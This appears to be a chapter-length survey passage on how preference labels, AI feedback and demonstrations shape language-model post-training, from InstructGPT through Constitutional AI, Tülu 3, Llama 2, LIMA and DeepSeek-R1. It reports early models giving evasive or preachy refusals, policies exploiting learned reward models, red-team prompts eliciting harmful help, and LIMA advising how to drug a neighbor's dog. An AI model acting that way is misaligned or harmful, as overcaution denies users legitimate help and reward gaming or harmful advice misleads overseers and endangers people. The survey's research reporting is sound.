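Another approach is to ask people directly what they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed short descriptions of how an AI model should behave, written by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Those who explained what they meant by truth disagreed. Some asked for expert consensus, others for all sides of a question, and a few for facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect.

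Some respondents wanted opposite things. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% were in favor, 33% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the model will say, 65% wanted them and 23% did not. All respondents were English-speaking online workers. They wrote only what came to mind, so the percentages measure how many people mentioned a view, not how many hold it. Two people who sorted the same answers into categories agreed only moderately.

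The disagreements still matter for RLHF because training can exaggerate a majority. Suppose labelers split 57 to 33 over two answers that differ only in how human they sound. The larger side has 63% of the votes, which the reward model represents as a score gap of 0.55. The policy that best trades score against KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the odds of the human-sounding answer rise by a factor of

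$$\exp(0.55/0.02) \approx 9 \times 10^{11}$$

with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02. Actual training stops far short of this optimum. But it pushes in the same direction for every user, and the 37% who preferred the other answer have no separate place in the score.

People's choices can also conflict with what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the same project and found 12 responses with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how people who want accurate answers can produce labels that reward inaccurate ones. Recruiting more varied labelers would not solve this unless they could also check the facts.

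Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that choices between two answers cannot capture conditional wishes, such as avoiding rude language unless the user asks for it, but this seems too strong. A reward model reads the prompt along with the answer, so it can learn to score rudeness differently when the user has asked for it, provided the labels include such cases. But it cannot satisfy two people who send the same prompt and want different answers. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that can adapt to the preferences of particular groups, but noted that such models might still affect people outside those groups.

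## Anthropic's assistants and Tülu 3: preference labels given by a model

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, trained its first assistants without the kind of commissioned demonstrations used to train InstructGPT. It collected preference labels in live conversations. Within a year, it was using a language model for part of the labeling.

### Choosing replies in a conversation

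Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with models that mostly had 52 billion parameters. At each turn the crowdworker wrote a message and chose one of two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for help with anything that can be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

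The team collected about 162,000 comparisons from three kinds of model:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, with an early reward model picking the best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The starting model learned to act like an assistant from a written prompt that contained sample conversations with a well-behaved one. The team then used context distillation, which trains a model to respond without a prompt much as it responds with one. Bai et al. consider this closer to prompting than to supervised fine-tuning. In their next project they skipped context distillation and began reinforcement learning from the base model, because the gains from reinforcement learning were so much larger. This doesn't show that preference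 labels are enough on their own, since the labels came from conversations with models that already behaved like assistants, and the sample conversations in the prompt were themselves a handful of demonstrations.

Anthropic managed its labelers much more loosely than OpenAI did, letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected them by how well they wrote, not by how they labeled. When the researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization project. Bai et al. suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model also did worse on it than on the rest of the data. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model fitted to many people's labels may learn their shared judgments without learning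 their individual mistakes.

The researchers told crowdworkers in the instructions that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

Anthropic used the weekly updates to test the value of fresh labels. The team trained one model on 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the starting model, and another on the same number drawn equally from all three sources in the table. The training settings were also the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This supports the batched collection that Ziegler and colleagues had recommended.

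Anthropic's larger models also did not show the alignment tax that OpenAI had reported, a loss of performance on standard benchmarks after RLHF. Its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Its small models lost performance. OpenAI had seen losses at 175 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain the difference between the two companies' results.

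### When helpful and harmless conflict

When a user asks for help planning a robbery, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one. Because of such conflicts, reward models trained mainly on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness labels, and vice versa. A reward model trained on both kinds could learn which standard applied to which request, and larger models did this better.

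Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the harmlessness labels. A refusal such as "I can't answer that" scores well on a harmful request and is much easier to learn than being helpful. Crowdworkers had also picked the more harmful reply at every turn of the red-team conversations, so the conversations grew steadily worse. The model could learn from these labels what to avoid, but after the first turn they contained few good replies to learn from. The researchers wanted a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of a harmful plan. For the time being, they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

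### Constitutional AI: the model revises its own answers

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) described an assistant trained to decline harmful requests without being evasive. The training used no human labels for harmlessness. Human guidance on harm came from a short list of written principles, which the team called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

The first stage produced demonstrations. The team gave red-team prompts to a model that it had trained with RLHF for helpfulness only, and the model's answers were often harmful. The team then instructed the model to criticize its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and next to rewrite the answer based on that criticism. Each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting.

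One prompt was the question about stealing from a grocery store that InstructGPT had answered. Anthropic's helpful-only model also complied at first and suggested taking small items when the store was busy. The first revision advised against theft and mentioned food banks. Later revisions made smaller changes, and the fourth critique contained a plainly confused objection that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. Critiques were often inaccurate, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when the team skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly.

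The process yielded about 730,000 revised answers to 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. To preserve helpfulness, the team added about 270,000 of the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests, then fine-tuned a base model on the combined set. A model trained with human preference labels had written all of these demonstrations, so the labels came before the demonstrations, whereas in InstructGPT they came after.

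### Constitutional AI: the model labels the pairs

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both answers and a principle from another set of 16. One principle favors the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The feedback model's prompt ended just before the choice, so the team could measure the probability of "(A)" and of "(B)" as the next text.

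If the feedback model gives (A) a probability of 0.3 and (B) 0.2, the label is 60% for A and 40% for B. The pairwise loss extends to such labels. With $p$ as the share for A,

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This loss is smallest when the score gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.41 for a label of 60% and 2.9 for a label of 95%. With a plain choice of A, where $p = 1$, widening the gap always lowers the loss. The graded labels worked much better than plain choices, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly accurate.

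The team also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually ended in a clear choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting every label to between 40% and 60% worked best, and it kept the target gap in reward score for any pair to at most 0.41.

The reward model was then trained on 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning proceeded as usual, starting from the model trained on the revised answers.

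Crowdworkers compared the new models with Anthropic's earlier assistants, which were trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They found the new models less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The new models were also almost never evasive.

This does not show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the two sets followed different standards. The older assistant was trained on human harmlessness labels from when crowdworkers judged only harm, which had probably rewarded evasion. For the new evaluation, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, so the older assistant was judged by a standard it had not been trained to meet.

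The mismatch does show a practical advantage of written principles. When developers change their minds about what makes a good answer, old human labels still reflect the old standard, but a model can quickly relabel every pair under revised principles. Anthropic soon found that models trained for too long became preachy, or ended replies to harmful requests with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which is the same overoptimization that occurs with human labels. The team rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and behavior seemed to improve, though the team did not measure by how much.

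Bai and colleagues also warned that a developer who needs fewer labelers may release a model that few people have observed, because labelers see a lot of a model's output.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran the cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study first posted in 2023. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model to label pairs that people had already labeled, taken from OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. For each task, the team trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, then trained a small PaLM 2 policy against each. Both policies started from the same SFT model, so only the labels differed. Because a judge model may favor whichever answer comes first, the team presented each pair in both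 orders and averaged the results.

Human evaluators then compared the policies:

| Comparison | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against SFT model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

The small differences between AI and human labels could all be due to chance. For harmlessness, evaluators rated answers one at a time and judged 88% harmless from the model trained with AI labels, 76% from the one trained with human labels and 64% from the SFT model. The gap between AI and human labels here is not due to chance, but it may reflect the weakness of the human labels as much as the quality of the AI ones. The human labels came from Anthropic's red-team data, which had loose instructions and poor agreement.

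The equal results are a little surprising, because the AI judge often disagreed with the human labels. It matched them on at most 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee et al. compare the 78% favorably with agreement between people on the same dataset, but the judge had an easier task, because they measured it only on summaries that the human labeler was confident about. A more likely reason for the equal results is that many of the disagreements were between answers of similar quality, where either label does little harm.

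Even the smallest PaLM 2, which agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, gave labels good enough to train a policy that beat the SFT model 68% of the time. The team also dropped the reward model altogether and had the small model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The rating was an average weighted by the probability the model gave each score, so an even split between 7 and 8 gave 7.5, which the program then rescaled. This raised the win rate on summaries to 74%. For helpful conversation, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still beat its starting point 66% of the time. A model can apparently recognize better answers than it usually writes, which fits the explanation from Swamy and colleagues that judging is simpler than writing.

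Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The models tested are now old, and larger judge models agreed with people more, so later models should be better at labeling.

### Tülu 3: GPT-4o as the only judge

In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of assistants trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, together with the full data and code. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training: supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 prompts with answers, DPO on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as math problems, where a program checks the answers.

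*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than people, labeled the preference pairs for Tülu 3. GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer to each prompt became the chosen one. The pool included Tülu 3's own SFT model, so part of the data was on-policy. The best mix had 354,192 pairs. The team used length-normalized DPO, which divides each log ratio by the length of the answer.

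For the 8-billion-parameter model, scores changed as follows after each round. Higher is better throughout.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate in open-ended chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
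| Average of all benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

The largest gain from the AI labels, by far, was on AlpacaEval 2, where a version of GPT-4 judges the answers. A model trained on GPT-4o's preferences should do well there whether or not people would prefer its answers. The math scores are more reliable evidence because those answers are either right or wrong. Safety scores fell during DPO in all three sizes of Tülu 3, so training on GPT-4o's ratings did not preserve the level of safety the models had reached through supervised fine-tuning.

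### What people still supplied

AI feedback moves human work to other parts of the process:

| | Constitutional AI | Lee et al., with AI labels | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | By crowdworkers and a model | Reddit posts and crowdworkers' conversations | By users, paid writers, volunteers and models |
| Standard for judging | 16 principles | Written instructions | Written rating instructions |
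| Human preference labels used directly | 135,296, for helpfulness | None | None |
| Human data behind the judge | Pretraining text | Pretraining text and instruction tuning | All of GPT-4o's training, including human feedback |

Tülu 3 relied heavily on people for its prompts. For supervised fine-tuning, Lambert and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from real conversations between users and GPT-4, and 16,632 from two collections written by expert annotators and volunteers. Those 16,632 are under 2% of the total but outnumber the 12,725 prompts behind InstructGPT's demonstrations. Models wrote another 30% in the role of an invented person, such as a machine learning researcher, but these prompts also started from human-written examples. The team wrote 33 examples by hand before generating about 30,000 requests with checkable constraints, such as an answer of exactly three paragraphs.

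The last row of the table matters for how far AI feedback can work without human preference labels. The judges in the main Constitutional AI experiments and in Lee et al.'s study had never trained on preference labels. They had learned from text that people wrote for other purposes, and this was enough for them to produce useful labels. Tülu 3's judge, GPT-4o, is a commercial assistant that OpenAI had already trained with human feedback. Some of the human judgments that OpenAI paid for therefore influenced Tülu 3 indirectly, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect them.

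### Does the judge's taste carry over?

Lee and colleagues warned that a judge's biases could enter the labels and grow stronger in the policy. In October 2026, Parikh looked for such an effect in models' brand recommendations, which nobody had intended to shape through training.

Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models most often answered Nike when asked simply to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common brand changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, generally from a market leader to a smaller or more specialized brand, such as from Google to DuckDuckGo.

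Three open model families, Tülu 3 8B and two versions of OLMo 3, come with saved copies from each stage of training. Parikh gave every copy the same short lists of brands and measured how much probability it gave the usual pick relative to the market leader. In Tülu 3, the pick's share was 54% in the base model, 58% after supervised fine-tuning, 69% after DPO and 68% at the end of training. DPO added 24 and 16 points in the OLMo models, although the smaller model's generated answers did not shift until the later reinforcement learning stage. These brands rarely appear in the preference data. In 260,000 OLMo pairs, three chosen answers and one rejected answer recommended the eventual pick.

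Preference training therefore fairly clearly changed tastes it did not explicitly cover. For example, the smaller OLMo model's probability of choosing pesto as a sauce rose from 5% in the base model to 67% after DPO. It is harder to tell whether the new tastes are the judge's. To test this, Parikh found product categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the Tülu base model's favorite. DPO moved Tülu 3 toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14.

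This is weak evidence for inheritance. Parikh used a newer GPT-4o than the one that rated Tülu 3's data, and the interval nearly reaches zero. There is also a simpler explanation, because Parikh found that DPO generally raised brands that were less obvious choices for the base model. The test always compared GPT-4o's brand with the base model's favorite, so GPT-4o's brand might have gained whichever model had been the judge. A control with equally unobvious brands that GPT-4o does not recommend would help to separate the two explanations. In a similar test, the OLMo models showed no clear movement toward brands that Qwen 3 32B recommends. Qwen 3 32B wrote many of the chosen answers, but OLMo's data has no single judge.

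### Values passed on through answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested a different route in a more controlled experiment. They trained pairs of Llama models to give opposite answers to American survey questions. Some pairs were split between Democratic and Republican views, and others by education or religion. Each model then served as a teacher, answering 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, a test of academic knowledge or a set of math problems, none of which asked for opinions. The team trained smaller student models to reproduce these answers, then gave the students the opinion survey.

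On questions covered by their training, the opposed teachers differed by an average of 62.8 points in how often they sided with the first group. Their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. The students differed in the same direction as their teachers for every subject and type of student, so some of the difference carried over, but less than a tenth.

Part of what transferred may have been a preference for certain answer numbers rather than values. The survey answers were numbered, and when Liu et al. reversed the order of the options, the trained models' apparent opinions usually reversed too. The models had evidently learned to favor certain numbers as well as certain views. Teachers also differed widely in how often they chose option 1 on the common-sense test, and a student could copy that habit. Number preferences cannot explain all of the transfer,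 because some also occurred through lettered options and written solutions to math problems.

The students copied a teacher's answers, as in supervised fine-tuning, rather than learning from a judge's choices between other models' answers. The finding therefore applies more directly to Tülu 3's model-written demonstrations than to its preference labels. But those demonstrations moved Tülu 3's brand choices by only 4 points, and the larger shift came with DPO.

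Another of Liu et al.'s experiments is closer to the case of a biased judge. They started with a model trained on a balanced mix of opinions and applied DPO with pairs in which the chosen answer was the Democratic one 60% of the time. On survey questions where the resulting model's answer matched either party's majority, it matched the Democratic majority 75% of the time. DPO could therefore turn a judge's slight lean on questions of opinion into a stronger one in the policy, when those opinions appear in the labels. The same would be true of human labelers with that lean.

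It is thus plausible but unproven that models inherit their judge's tastes through preference labels. Researchers could settle the question with Lee et al.'s design. They would have two judges with known, different tastes label the same pairs, then check whether the policies trained on those labels differ as the judges do on unrelated questions.

### Anthropic's training in 2026

Anthropic still uses a constitution and published a new one for its Claude models in 2026. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write that post-training now often includes synthetic data generated from constitutions or similar documents, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, but the statement describes the field in general, not how any Claude model was trained, and the paper gives no proportions of synthetic data to human feedback.

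Their own results show why neither source of labels is safe to trust by itself. They studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality or take over decisions that depend on the user's values, for example by writing every message the user sends to a romantic interest. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more approval than average. A reward model explicitly trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

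## Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1: how many demonstrations are needed

Two well-known projects reduced the need for human demonstrations, as AI feedback does for human preference labels. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for the chat version of Llama 2, released in July 2023, at fewer than 28,000 and had its labelers make more than a million comparisons. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained without any demonstrations to solve math and programming problems.

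### Why Meta stopped at 27,540

Meta began with public instruction data, but *Llama 2* (2023) describes many of these datasets as lacking the diversity and quality that a chat assistant needs. The team got notably better results when it set aside millions of these examples and instead used several thousand carefully written ones from paid vendors. Labelers wrote both the prompt and the answer, such as a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements and the poem itself. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, about twice as many as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

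The decision followed a check of 180 examples, in which the team compared labelers' answers with its fine-tuned model's. The team was surprised to find that the model's answers were often as good. Training on demonstrations makes a model imitate the labelers' writing, so more demonstrations add little once the model writes about as well as the labelers do. But the check was small, and it compared answers rather than training runs. Training a second model on twice as many demonstrations would have been a direct test.

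Many people on the Llama 2 team initially preferred demonstrations, because a demonstration gives the model a target for every token while a comparison gives it a single choice. They changed their minds during the project. Even good labelers varied a lot in how well they wrote, and the fine-tuned model copied their weak answers too. People can also judge writing that is better than their own. Training on preferences gradually eliminated the worst answers, at least according to the reward model's scores.

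Comparing answers may be easier than writing them, but it still isn't easy. In Meta's final human evaluation of helpfulness, three people judged each pair of answers. Their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest when the two models were about equally good.

Meta also went back to demonstrations to teach the model a sense of time. It collected 1,000 examples tied to particular dates, such as the question of how long ago Barack Obama became president.

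### A new batch of comparisons every week

For each comparison, a labeler wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had used for its first assistants.

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches, much as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended, and gathered new labels on the latest model's answers before each of the five rounds of training. Up to the fourth round, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt and Meta fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest. After that, Meta added PPO. Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 models on answers selected from the largest model's output.

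In rejection sampling, the model writes answers, and a reward model trained on preference labels selects the best ones as new demonstrations. Meta therefore still trained on demonstrations but no longer paid people to write most of them. When the third version of the model learned only from the second version's answers, it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta reported that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this, but gave no figures.

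Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third round. Those scores may favor a model trained to raise them, so Meta also asked GPT-4 to judge, and it gave the final version a win rate of more than 60%. Human evaluators found a smaller difference. On about 4,000 prompts, they preferred the largest Llama 2 model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. They judged a different set of prompts from GPT-4, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The evidence for steady gains from round to round comes from model judges, while the human evaluation shows only that Llama 2 ended up about level with ChatGPT.

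### Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

Anthropic had found that helpfulness and harmlessness labels often conflict, so Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Both started from versions of the chat model so that they would have the chat model's knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might score invented facts highly because it cannot recognize them.

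The helpfulness model correctly predicted 63.2% of labelers' choices about helpfulness, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. On choices about safety, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. These averages include many near-ties. When labelers had called one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model correctly predicted 80.7% of choices about helpfulness, and the safety model 94.3% of choices about safety.

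Meta used these grades in training by subtracting a margin $m$ from the score gap in the pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The margin is larger when the labeler's preference was stronger. For a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes harder to separate the two scores. Adding the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

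During PPO, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Helpfulness therefore could not offset a low safety score. At the 0.15 threshold, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers.

The safety labels also show a limit of comparisons. In 35% of the safety pairs, both answers were unsafe, so the label recorded only which was less bad.

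### LIMA: a thousand selected answers

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), published two months before Llama 2, suggested that even 27,540 demonstrations might be more than necessary. It fine-tuned the largest model of Meta's first LLaMA generation, with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without using reinforcement learning or training a reward model.

The researchers took 400 of the examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of answer, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person.

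LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens, more than all of InstructGPT's demonstrations together, because a wikiHow article is much longer than a typical InstructGPT answer. Although LIMA used no preference labels in training, human preferences influenced which examples went into the dataset. From Stack Exchange, the team took only the top answer to a question, and only if it had a score of at least 10 from the votes of users judging its quality.

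Crowdworkers compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts. The figures below include ties.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer at least as good |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

LIMA therefore lost outright to GPT-4 on 57% of prompts. Its result against DaVinci003 is surprising, but it is weak evidence about the value of preference labels because the two models differed in both base model and demonstrations. To measure what preference labels add, Zhou and colleagues would have had to train LIMA itself further with RLHF. The fifth comparison is cleaner because Alpaca used the same 65-billion-parameter base model as LIMA, fine-tuned on 52,000 model-generated examples. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA, so in this case a small set of good examples was more useful than a large set of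 weaker ones.

Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's how-to questions. Using up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not improve the results.

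The team also tested LIMA in ten live conversations, although all its demonstrations had been single exchanges. It failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 example conversations and repeated the training, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

LIMA was less reliable on harmful requests. Its training data had only 13 examples that refused or partly refused a request, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. In one test prompt, a user wanted to put something in a neighbor's dog's food to stop it barking, and LIMA recommended an antihistamine and described the tablet sizes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unlucky sampling or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer.

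### Does fine-tuning mostly teach format?

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with their superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. The 30 conversations fit this hypothesis, since so few examples could hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch.

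The evidence supports the hypothesis less well for reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), models fine-tuned on 100 examples of math problems or questions that require combining several facts learned the right style, but their answers were still wrong. Their reasoning kept improving with more examples. The study also found that a model's total mistakes correlated more strongly with its reasoning errors than with its formatting errors. This is weaker evidence, because the total includes reasoning errors and the difference between the correlations was small on math.

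Format and ability are also hard to separate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the stylistic part of what alignment had taught a model and added only that part to the base model. Most of the changes affected words that organize an answer, such as "To find" at the start or "Therefore" before a conclusion. With these changes, the base model worked through problems in steps and reached the right answer more consistently. A change of format can thus improve accuracy if it makes the model reason before it answers.

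Part of the dispute comes from the vague wording of the hypothesis. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), supporters of the hypothesis have offered evidence that a few examples, changes to a few parameters, or a good prompt is enough. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training. Both can be right, because a little training may bring most of the improvement while the rest requires a lot more. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

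The number of demonstrations needed seems to depend on what they are supposed to teach. Hundreds or a few thousand good ones can establish a style. Better reasoning takes more training, but not necessarily on human demonstrations.

### R1-Zero: learning from checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature*) describes two models, both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. The researchers suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people tend to write down the finished argument and omit the checking and false starts.

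A program computed the reward. For math problems, it gave 1 if the model's final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on test cases. It also checked whether the model had put its reasoning and answer between the required markers, and this counted equally toward the reward. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to check automatically. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

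DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. It replaces PPO's second network with a group of answers to the same question, here 16, and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct. Then $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one answer is correct, its $A_i$ is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

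This means the base model must already succeed some of the time. DeepSeek's base model started at 15.6% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school math competition. At that rate, if all problems were equally hard, 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct solution. GPT-2's occasional copying had given reinforcement learning a similar start in summarization.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, and no person had to judge them. Its AIME score rose to 77.9%, a striking result in early 2025, although later models score much higher. Its solutions also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

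R1-Zero's post-training used no demonstrations, but its base model had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. DeepSeek also found that some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model had substantial potential for reasoning, which training brought out. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, except that bringing out this potential took large-scale reinforcement learning, which is far more than training the model on format.

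### What R1 added back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. Neither fault lowered its reward if the final answer was correct and the markers were in place. The model was also weak at writing and at general questions, which its training did not cover.

For the second model, R1, DeepSeek brought back demonstrations. The team took several thousand problems, had R1-Zero solve each one several times, and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more solutions in the same way, and people checked the results. People edited and checked these demonstrations but did not have to solve the problems. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning in the first person because users found it more engaging, though it warned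 that this style might also make them trust the model too much.

R1's training had four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the example solutions.
2. It used reinforcement learning on checked answers, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but it made the reasoning easier to read.
3. It fine-tuned the base model again, this time on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning examples that the stage 2 model had written and that had passed a check for correctness. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came largely from the data behind an earlier DeepSeek assistant.
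4. It ran reinforcement learning on a mix of checked problems and general requests, with reward models scoring the general answers.

DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. The preference labels were AI feedback from DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, which judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset. It trained a separate safety model on answers marked as safe or unsafe.

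DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. When it trained longer against the helpfulness model, the score kept rising while the policy's results on programming problems fell, another case of overoptimization. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated to cover R1) suggests that such rewards work only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust.

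The table shows scores after each stage. They are useful here for comparing the stages, not for judging what models can do now.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
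| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

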